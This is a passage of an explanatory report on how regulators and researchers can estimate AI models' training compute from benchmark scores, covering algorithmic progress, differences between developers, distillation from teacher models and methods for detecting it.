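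Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near the extremes do little to determine its position.

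The fit uses no data on compute, so a researcher can compare the index with compute without having built the relationship in. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b is the quality of the training method, and k is the gain in capability from more compute. The paper estimates k as 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 for three Llama families, each trained with one recipe, for an average of 0.168. At that average, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

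To turn a capability gap into a ratio of compute, the checker calculates e^(gap ÷ k). GPT-4.5 is 0.32 units above GPT-4o. If OpenAI trained both with equal efficiency, GPT-4.5 would have needed 6.7 times as much compute with the average k, 5 times with the highest and 14 times with the lowest. The range comes from a difference between model families that the researchers couldn't explain. They also considered estimating k from all models at once, but newer models were trained with both more compute and better methods, so this would probably make k too high and the estimated compute ratio too low.

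Epoch AI's list of large models gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5, a ratio of 1.7. Better training methods could explain the gap between 1.7 and 6.7, but so could an error in either estimation method. OpenAI is not known to have published a compute figure for either model.

A single number also hides a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A checker who used mostly coding benchmarks would therefore tend to overestimate the compute of Anthropic's models. The index reduces this problem by averaging over many subjects, though its makers acknowledge that their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The index also weights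 all benchmarks equally, so splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight.

The index correlates closely with most individual benchmarks (median 0.90, range 0.46 to 0.96, according to Epoch AI), partly because it is built from them. Combining benchmarks reduces the random error in a model's score, but not the error from differences in training efficiency.

### Closed models and later disclosures

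Epoch AI has estimated the compute of several closed models from their scores:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6×10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6×10^25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10^25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 |

All four estimates are above the AI Act's threshold, but dividing the first two by 2.2, the method's average error, puts them below it. Dividing by 5, the top of the error range, would put even GPT-4o below it.

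The closest thing to a later check on the estimate of 3.6×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". For Mistral Large, Epoch AI assumes that an H100 costs 1.9 euros an hour and runs at 30% of its peak speed, so that 20 million euros buys 1.1×10^25 FLOP. At that rate, training Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about 64 million euros. This is compatible with Amodei's remark, but so is a much lower figure. Anthropic made a similar comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. Such vague costs can reveal only large errors in a compute estimate, perhaps tenfold or more.

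Amodei also said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't involve a larger or more expensive model. That matters because a model trained on a stronger model's outputs could score well even if its own training used little compute.

Epoch AI gave benchmark scores more weight than the developer's statement when it estimated the training compute of Inflection-2.5, a model from the American company Inflection AI. The company said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch AI instead listed 1.0×10^25, the figure the company had reported for the older Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks. But better training could also explain the higher scores. The statement and the listed figure can both be right if GPT-4 used at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which is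 well within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI didn't apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because improved training methods would probably have made the estimate too high. It also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because their scores depend on compute used after training. It still judged that these models were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, since they matched or beat earlier models thought to exceed that level and their developers had enough chips.

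Video generators have few shared benchmarks, so Epoch AI relied on people's preferences to compare them. It judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP because they did better than Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than that, and because OpenAI and Google had more computing resources. This evidence supports a guess about whether a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't show how much compute the model used.

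Estimates like these can mislead anyone who reuses them. If a researcher adds GPT-4o and its 3.8×10^25 FLOP to the data for a new curve, the point will lie close to the old curve because the figure came from that curve. The new fit will look more precise but contain no new information about compute. Epoch AI therefore records how it estimated each model's compute, and advises researchers to leave out figures based on benchmarks when they study how scores depend on compute. A checker who copies a figure from a secondary list without this label could end up using a model's scores to confirm an estimate made from those same scores.

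## How algorithmic progress widens the error

If the reference models are older than the model being checked, its capability-equivalent compute is usually more than its developer used, because developers keep finding better training methods and better data. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress and express it as a factor, g, by which the compute needed for a given score falls each year.

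### Correcting for the age of the reference models

If the reference models came out t years before the model under test, the correction is

true compute ≈ capability-equivalent compute ÷ g^t

Suppose a model scores as well as reference models that used 3×10^25 FLOP and came out a year earlier. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3 each year, the new model probably used about 10^25 FLOP. If the reference models were only six months older, the correction would be the square root of 3, or about 1.7×, and the estimate would be 1.7×10^25 FLOP.

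A checker who skips the correction will suspect honest developers of under-reporting, and one who corrects too much will miss real under-reporting. The formula also uses one value of g for all years, amounts of compute and developers, which is a large simplification. It relies on release dates too, although a developer may finish training months before release. An error of three months in t changes the result by 1.3× if g is 3 and by 2× if g is 16.

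### How researchers measure the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured progress by loss. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published or measured losses on Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank, a long-used test text. They started from the Chinchilla formula but dropped the floor, E, which their data couldn't pin down. They then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

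effective parameters = N × e^(a × t) and effective tokens = D × e^(b × t)

Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows by a factor of g = e^(a + b) each year. In the preferred fit of "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models", effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7, or 3 when rounded. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to growth of 6.3× down to 1.8× a year. The paper tests around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best together gave an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A doubling time of 1.5 months would mean growth of 256× a year.

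In their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used the average slope of the Llama families, k = 0.168, to calculate the quality of the training method, b, for any model of known compute. Among models that advanced the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The researchers left out distilled models, which learn from other models' outputs. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. When k is small, extra compute explains little of the rise in capability, so the calculation attributes more of it to better methods. The Llama 2 models give g = 4, the original Llama models 5 and the Llama 3.1 models 20, and the confidence intervals for the three families run from 1 to 50. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also repeated the calculation with the models that had the best training methods at each date,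 instead of the most capable ones, and got 9× a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the highest figures. Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a subjectively weighted average.

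Each line is based on only two to eight models, and the yearly rates range from 2× to 30,000×. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly 40× a year. Its scores came from its reasoning mode, but the two base models, before post-training, were also very close in ability.

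Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study covers only pretraining and measures how well models predict general text. Benchmark scores also improve when developers get better at post-training or choose data that teach the tested skills. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2025 paper, thinks that 3× is too low for progress on benchmarks but that Scher's figures are too high. He argues that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and that more test questions have leaked over time. Shah and Scher still made similar forecasts for the year to September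 2026. Shah expected the compute needed to reach a particular level of the index to fall about 13-fold, and Scher 20-fold.

The correction should include the effect of training for benchmarks, even if that training doesn't make a model more useful. Such training raises the new model's score and therefore its capability-equivalent compute, so g has to include the same effect to cancel it. A checker should estimate g from the same measure used for the model, whether that is benchmark scores or held-out loss.

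Scher also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it, rather than progress at the frontier. Followers know that the capability is achievable, and they can train on the first model's outputs. His trend lines also start with the first model to reach a level, whose developer may have used far more compute than necessary, and then follow only the models that used the least compute. They show how little compute a very efficient developer could have used, and a typical developer would have used more. A rate of 16× or 60× therefore gives the low end of a checker's compute range.

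Price trends can't be used to estimate g. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3× to 4× a year that appear to confirm one another, but one of them is based on the falling price of running models, which the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

### How the gain changes with scale

Algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed by a different factor for small models than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A new method with C ÷ f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C operations. The g^t formula assumes that f is the same for every C.

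To test this, the researchers trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, but the changes developers have made to transformers since 2017 gave about the same small gain at every size they tried.

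Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that training had become 3,360 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, or about 2.1× a year since 2012. The switch to early transformers accounts for 352×, the better balance between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann's team recommended in 2022 for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. None of the experiments used more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers at least about four orders of magnitude.

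Developers have already adopted both of the large changes, so neither will make next year's model more efficient than this year's. In Gundlach and colleagues' series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. A g of 3 estimated from the years 2012 to 2023 is therefore a poor guide to the difference in efficiency between two transformers trained a year apart.

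g may still be far from 1, because the experiments didn't test improvements in data or post-training. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of the measured gains, although new designs have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest held text from across the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model. In these small-scale tests, better data explained most of the improvement.

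The size of the data effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison whose makers claim a tenfold saving for their own dataset, but it also found most older web datasets within 3× of one another. Gains from data are especially hard for a checker to see, because an open model's configuration file reveals its design, but the release doesn't have to show how the developer filtered the text.

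### The Densing Law

A related trend concerns a model's parameters instead of its training compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the smallest number that a reference model would need for the same scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density among open base models has doubled about every 3.3 months since 2023, although the paper notes that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

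If developers kept the number of training tokens fixed, this trend would cut training compute 12-fold a year, but they usually train small models on more text. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, which came out nine months earlier, but Meta trained the newer model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Epoch AI lists 7.2×10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B, only 11% less than the 8.1×10^23 it lists for Llama 2 70B. Putting the Densing Law's rate into the g^t formula would therefore overcorrect.

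### Working through the correction

The table gives the estimated training compute of a model that scores as well as reference models that are one or two years older and were trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain, g | Basis | References one year old (FLOP) | References two years old (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.8×10^25 | 2.3×10^25 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
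| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 study | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's review | 1.0×10^25 | 1.0×10^24 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6.3×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 |

With one-year-old references, the model's estimated training compute is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if g is 3 and below it if g is 16. The estimate equals the threshold at g = 10, which is Ho's best guess. With two-year-old references, it equals the threshold when g is about 3.2, so even the 2024 study's slow rate of 3 puts the estimate only just above the threshold.

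The error grows exponentially with the age of the references. Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year leaves a 5-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates after six months, a 25-fold gap after one year and a 625-fold gap after two. The extreme values are also implausible. The last figure in the table, 2.8×10^22 FLOP, would train an 8-billion-parameter model on only about 580 billion tokens. No one has shown that such a small run can match a 10^26 FLOP model from two years earlier. Ho and colleagues warned against this kind of extrapolation in 2024. Their trend implied a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but they observed no saving that large in their data.

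The correction reconciles some of the earlier estimates for GPT-4o. Its GPQA Diamond score gave 4.5×10^26 FLOP with GPT-4 as the reference and 2.6×10^25 with Llama 3.1 405B. That version of GPT-4 came out 11 months before GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B came out two months after it. If g is about 13, the corrected estimates agree at roughly 4.3×10^25. But Nemotron-4 340B and DeepSeek-V2, which came out within about a month of GPT-4o, gave estimates of 6.9×10^25 and 3.8×10^24. No plausible yearly rate can explain an 18-fold difference between estimates based on models released so close together.

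### Differences between developers at one date

Some developers have better data and methods than others, so models released at the same time can need very different amounts of compute to reach the same score.

| Models | Time between releases | Performance | Difference in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron-4 340B | Five weeks | Both 42% on GPQA Diamond | 18× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 | About a week | Same five-point band of the Intelligence Index | About 10× |
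| GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 | About a month | Similar | About 5× |

Only the first comparison uses parameter and token counts that the developers published. The other two rely on outside estimates of compute, so some of the difference may be estimation error. Epoch AI points out that attributing the fivefold gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 to a month of algorithmic progress would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

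More compute doesn't guarantee a higher score, even among models of similar age. Epoch AI lists 34% on GPQA Diamond for Mistral Large, released in February 2024 with an estimated 1.1×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% ten weeks later with 1.0×10^24. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, DeepSeek-V2 was about 50 times as efficient. Ten weeks of progress would account for a factor of only 1.7, even if g were 16. Noise in the scores could change the result by a factor of two or so, and the compute estimate for Mistral Large comes from a reported training cost, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is probably still much larger than the time between the releases can explain.

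The spread between developers adds another factor to the formula:

true compute ≈ capability-equivalent compute ÷ (g^t × r)

Here r is how many times more efficient the developer is than the developers of the reference models, after allowing for the difference in dates. A better estimate of g doesn't improve the estimate of r. Suppose a model's capability-equivalent compute is 10^26 FLOP on one-year-old references, and g is 3. A developer of average efficiency would have used 3.3×10^25 FLOP. If the developer declares 5×10^24 FLOP, r would have to be 6.7 for the claim to be true. That is well within the range of differences in the table, so the checker can't reject the claim.

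An outsider can't measure r for a developer that keeps its methods secret. The score reflects compute and efficiency together, so the checker can't calculate r without the true compute, or the true compute without r. The checker can only judge whether the r implied by a declaration is unusual compared with known values, which come from developers who publish their compute. Closed developers may have better methods, or worse ones that they make up for with larger budgets.

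Differences between developers also make g harder to estimate. The 2024 study assumed that every developer used equally good methods at any given time, which Epoch AI now describes as clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

### Reducing the error

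The simplest remedy is to use newer reference models. If the references are three months old, the correction is 1.3× at g = 3 and 2× at g = 16, so the choice between the two rates changes the result by only 1.5×. That difference grows to 5.3× at one year and 28× at two years. However, newer references do not reduce the spread between developers.

There may also be too few recent reference models. Epoch AI's table of GPQA scores gives no compute figure for GPT-4o or for any Claude or Gemini model, so the references are mostly open models. If no recent reference scores as high as the model under test, the checker has to extrapolate or use older references. Some of the listed compute figures are also uncertain. The 1.2×10^25 FLOP for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, relies on a guess that it has 200 billion parameters, and any error in that guess carries over to estimates that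 use GLM-4 as a reference.

Comparing a model with earlier ones from the same developer removes much of the uncertainty in r, because the developer's data, staff and software carry over. Such comparisons can also measure g for that developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with about the same training compute, and Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison.

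But methods can change quickly within one company. In Epoch AI's tests, Llama 3.1 70B scored seven points higher on GPQA Diamond than Llama 3 70B, which has the same listed compute. An estimate based on these scores would put the newer model's compute at 3.8 times the older model's. Random error could explain much of the gap, since the two scores have standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.7 points. The two Qwen models, though, came from one company within eight months and differed about tenfold in compute.

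The safest comparison is with models of different sizes trained using the same recipe. A regulator could rarely make this comparison for a closed model, because its developer would have to publish the compute used to train the smaller models.

A developer that declares unusually little compute could instead give the regulator a list of the improvements in its method and the compute each one saves. The regulator shouldn't multiply these savings together, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes separately, the gains multiplied to 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×, so multiplying overstated the gain by a factor of 2.7.

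As with held-out loss, a better test is a small training run with the developer's recipe. The regulator could compare the compute it needs with that of a run using a public recipe, which measures r without relying on the large model's declared compute. The test could still mislead if the recipe's advantage depends on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3×10^16, according to Epoch AI. A University of Chicago team also found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. An honest developer with a method of this kind could therefore fail a small test. Running the comparison at several sizes would show whether the advantage grows, but the regulator would still have to extrapolate it to the size of the declared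 model.

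## Models trained on the outputs of other models

A developer can also need less compute than expected if it uses distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student can then reach scores that would normally take far more compute than its own training used, because it benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. An accurate report of the student's training compute will therefore look too low when checked against its benchmark scores.

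In the simplest method, the teacher writes answers or worked solutions, and the student trains on this synthetic data as it would on any other text. A teacher can also supply soft labels, which are its probabilities for every possible next token. Both methods save compute. Soft labels show the student which alternatives were nearly as likely as the token that came next, and a teacher can write thousands of solutions that include every step, which web pages rarely do.

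### Scores that the student's own compute doesn't explain

Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on synthetic data. The fine-tuning added about 2% to the compute used in its original training and raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68%. A gain on one benchmark is easy to get this way, but small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones. Larger released models have also improved this way on harder tests.

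Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training compute was about 8.4×10^23 FLOP. About 40% of the tokens were synthetic, and Microsoft describes OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model's teacher. In Microsoft's tests, Phi-4 scored 56% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scored 51%.

A month later, DeepSeek released six smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. One of them started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49% for the original in Microsoft's tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them took about 1.7×10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the 7.9×10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for training Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size. Some of the gain came because the fine-tuned model learned to write out long reasoning before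 answering.

Meta's Llama 4 family, from April 2025, includes a large teacher and smaller students. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the students, has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. Its teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta was still training Behemoth when it released Maverick. Meta reported GPQA Diamond scores of 70% for Maverick and 74% for Behemoth.

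The table shows the training compute a checker would infer from these scores. It uses Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model (51% with 3.8×10^25 FLOP) and the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Model | Own training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | Capability-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 8.4×10^23 | 56% | 9.9×10^25 | about 120× |
| DeepSeek's Llama 70B student | 7.9×10^24 | 65% | 5.6×10^26 | about 70× |
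| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2×10^24 | 70% | 1.5×10^27 | about 650× |

Training on the teachers' outputs doesn't explain the whole ratio. The students came out five to nine months after the reference model, and at a yearly gain of 10×, general progress would explain a factor of 2.6 to 5. The scores also come from the developers' own tests, and linear extrapolation becomes less reliable further from the reference score. But even after correcting for age, a checker would conclude that these figures are 20 to 130 times too low.

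### Counting the teacher's compute

Erben and colleagues separate the compute used to train the model that generates synthetic data, to run that model, and to train the student on its output. The next table adds up these three amounts, in FLOP, for the same three models.

| Computation included | DeepSeek's Llama 70B student | Phi-4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 7.9×10^24 | 8.4×10^23 | 2.2×10^24 |
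| Plus running the teacher | 7.9×10^24 | 1.0×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 |
| Plus training the teacher | 1.2×10^25 | 3.9×10^25 | 6.7×10^25 |

All three models used less compute in their own training than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but counting the teacher's training puts them above it. For Maverick, adding the compute used to run the teacher is enough to cross the threshold.

The Phi-4 figures are calculated on the assumption that GPT-4o wrote all of the roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, that it had 200 billion active parameters and that none of its output was discarded. The last row of that column uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which is based on benchmark scores. The Maverick figures are calculated on the assumption that Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens and ran a separate pass over each of Maverick's tokens. Meta said it reused passes from Behemoth's own training for most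 of the data, so the true extra compute was lower, but there is no obvious way to divide the compute of a shared pass between two models.

The European Commission and Erben and colleagues generally leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how much of the teacher's compute contributed to better data, or convert a student's improvement back into operations. Their example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset that drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Counting the teacher's training in full would also add R1's training compute to the total for each of DeepSeek's six students.

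Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to run the teacher when it generates reusable text, partly because a developer that generates data itself shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys the same data. They would include the compute used to produce soft labels, because it serves one particular training run. This distinction is weaker if the teacher doesn't change during training, because its probabilities then don't depend on the student, and a developer could store and reuse them.

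The distinction often makes little difference. When the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned its Tülu 405B model on preferences between answers, computing the original model's probabilities and training on the answers together took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than pretraining. The compute becomes large when a big teacher model labels the pretraining data, as Behemoth did.

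Leaving the teacher's compute out of a student's declared total creates a loophole, since a developer could train a large model, keep it private and release only a student with a small total. Developers could instead declare the teacher and the number of tokens it generated separately, without adding them to the student's total. A regulator would then know where the capability came from without having to decide how much of the teacher's compute to attribute to the student.

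### Allegations in 2026

Several American companies say that developers also distil rivals' models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, request records and other technical evidence, which outsiders can't examine. None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

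Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. If so, their compute figures are low partly because they drew on the capabilities of those models. But Anthropic competes with them and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It says that leading developers, including itself, routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones.

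The exchanges contain very few tokens by pretraining standards. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. A check of total tokens or chip hours would miss them. They could still raise the student's scores substantially, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples show, but we can't tell by how much from the number of exchanges alone.

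In September, several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

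Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. The Straits Times carried the findings in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. According to the article, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

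Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* cites a document describing how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model designs for their progress. A benchmark check can't separate training on another model's outputs from these improvements, because both raise the score without raising the compute.

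### Shared wrong answers

Correct answers are weak evidence of distillation, since two models can learn the same fact from the same web page. Wrong answers to rare questions are more telling. If two models both give 1874 as the founding year of a town founded in 1810, one may have learned the mistake from the other, because there are hundreds of other wrong years to choose from. Li measures this with the harder questions from his knowledge test:

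shared-error rate = questions with the same wrong answer ÷ questions that both models answer wrongly

Li measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong, not counting refusals as wrong answers. For models from different companies, the median rate is zero and the mean is 2%. For versions of one model that share the same weights, it is 30 to 55%. Li treats a rate of 30% or more as a sign of shared weights, and 10 to 30% as a sign of a common ancestor or distillation. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 reaches 36 to 50% with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models, which suggests that it was trained on the outputs of several models.

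The test is easy to run because it needs only the models' answers, but individual results are uncertain. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions that both got wrong, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 59%. Li considers the sample too small to rule out an innocent explanation. Two models can make the same natural mistake, for instance by giving the founding year of a better-known town with the same name. An error in the answer key can also make two unrelated models that both know the right answer appear to share a wrong one. Li corrected several such errors in his data.

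The shared-error rate is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model was the teacher or whether both learned from a third. Llama 3.1 70B looks like the teacher of many models, including Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Li thinks this is probably because so many developers used it to generate data. The test can also miss distillation, because a student that learned only mathematics or coding from its teacher would be unlikely to pick up the teacher's mistakes about obscure towns.

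### Tests that use probabilities, proxy models or watermarks

A student should find its teacher's writing easier to predict than other models' writing. But some teachers write more predictable text than others, so the loss alone is misleading. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier version of the suspect model:

score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's text − suspect's loss on the same text

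Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.50 on teacher A's text and 0.80 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's losses were 0.52 and 1.10. The suspect's loss is lower on A's text, but the score, which is the drop in loss from the earlier version, is 0.02 for A and 0.30 for B, so B is more likely to be the teacher.

The researchers fine-tuned small models on the outputs of three known teachers and kept the 19 students that improved. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students. Raw loss without the earlier version identified the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students, compared with 25% for guessing, and for none of the other two teachers' students. Among real models, the method picked DeepSeek-R1 as the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

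These results are impressive, but the researchers tested only students that had a single teacher and were fine-tuned at the last stage of training. The method also needs the suspected student's token probabilities, which most commercial APIs don't fully provide, and an earlier version of the student from before the teacher influenced it. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused a rival of distillation, though the researchers have published their code.

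Other tests have done as well under narrower conditions. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained one set of proxy models on a teacher's reasoning and another on reference answers alone, then checked which set a suspect model more closely resembled. Their test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they tried it with only one teacher and one student design. It may not distinguish this teacher's students from another's, because the second set of proxies was not trained on any model's reasoning.

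*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) instead compares how mixture-of-experts models route tokens to experts, using proxy models to imitate the routing of closed models. It reports 100% accuracy on versions of OLMoE, a small open model, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

A teacher's developer can make it easier to detect students trained on its outputs by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to those outputs. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on students of 24 designs, with up to 8.2 billion parameters. When the student's developer sampled less varied text from the teacher, the test still detected every student under the simplest watermark setting, but only about half under a more complex one. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can weaken or remove watermarks.

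A verifier would also have to test many possible teachers, which raises the chance of a false match. At a 2% significance level, a model with no teacher has a 33% chance of at least one false match among 20 candidates, if the tests are independent. A stricter level reduces this risk but misses more real cases. None of these tests measures how many points the student gained from its teacher, so a verifier can't use a positive result to correct the compute estimate.

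### Interpreting a score that is too high

A verifier should start with the evidence that distillation doesn't affect. The declared compute must still be consistent with the student's parameter count, token count and chip hours. If the developer distilled only during post-training, the base checkpoint's loss should also match what scaling laws predict for the claimed parameters and tokens. If the records behind these figures are genuine, a developer that passes these checks has a much stronger case for its declared compute than its benchmark scores suggest.

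Factual recall can help explain the remaining gap. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond but answered only 3% of SimpleQA's short factual questions, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. Reasoning well ahead of recall is typical of a small model that learned skills from a larger one. A large undeclared pretraining run on ordinary web text would usually raise recall as well. Heavy data filtering or frequent refusals can produce the same pattern, though, so it is only a hint.

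Evidence of distillation makes it more plausible that a developer reported its compute honestly, but doesn't prove it, because a developer can distil a model and still under-report its compute. Finding no such evidence is even less informative, since the teacher may be a private model that the verifier never tested. The verifier should therefore ask the developer to name its teachers and state how much text or how many soft labels they produced, then check whether a small model trained on a sample of that material improves as much as the developer claims.

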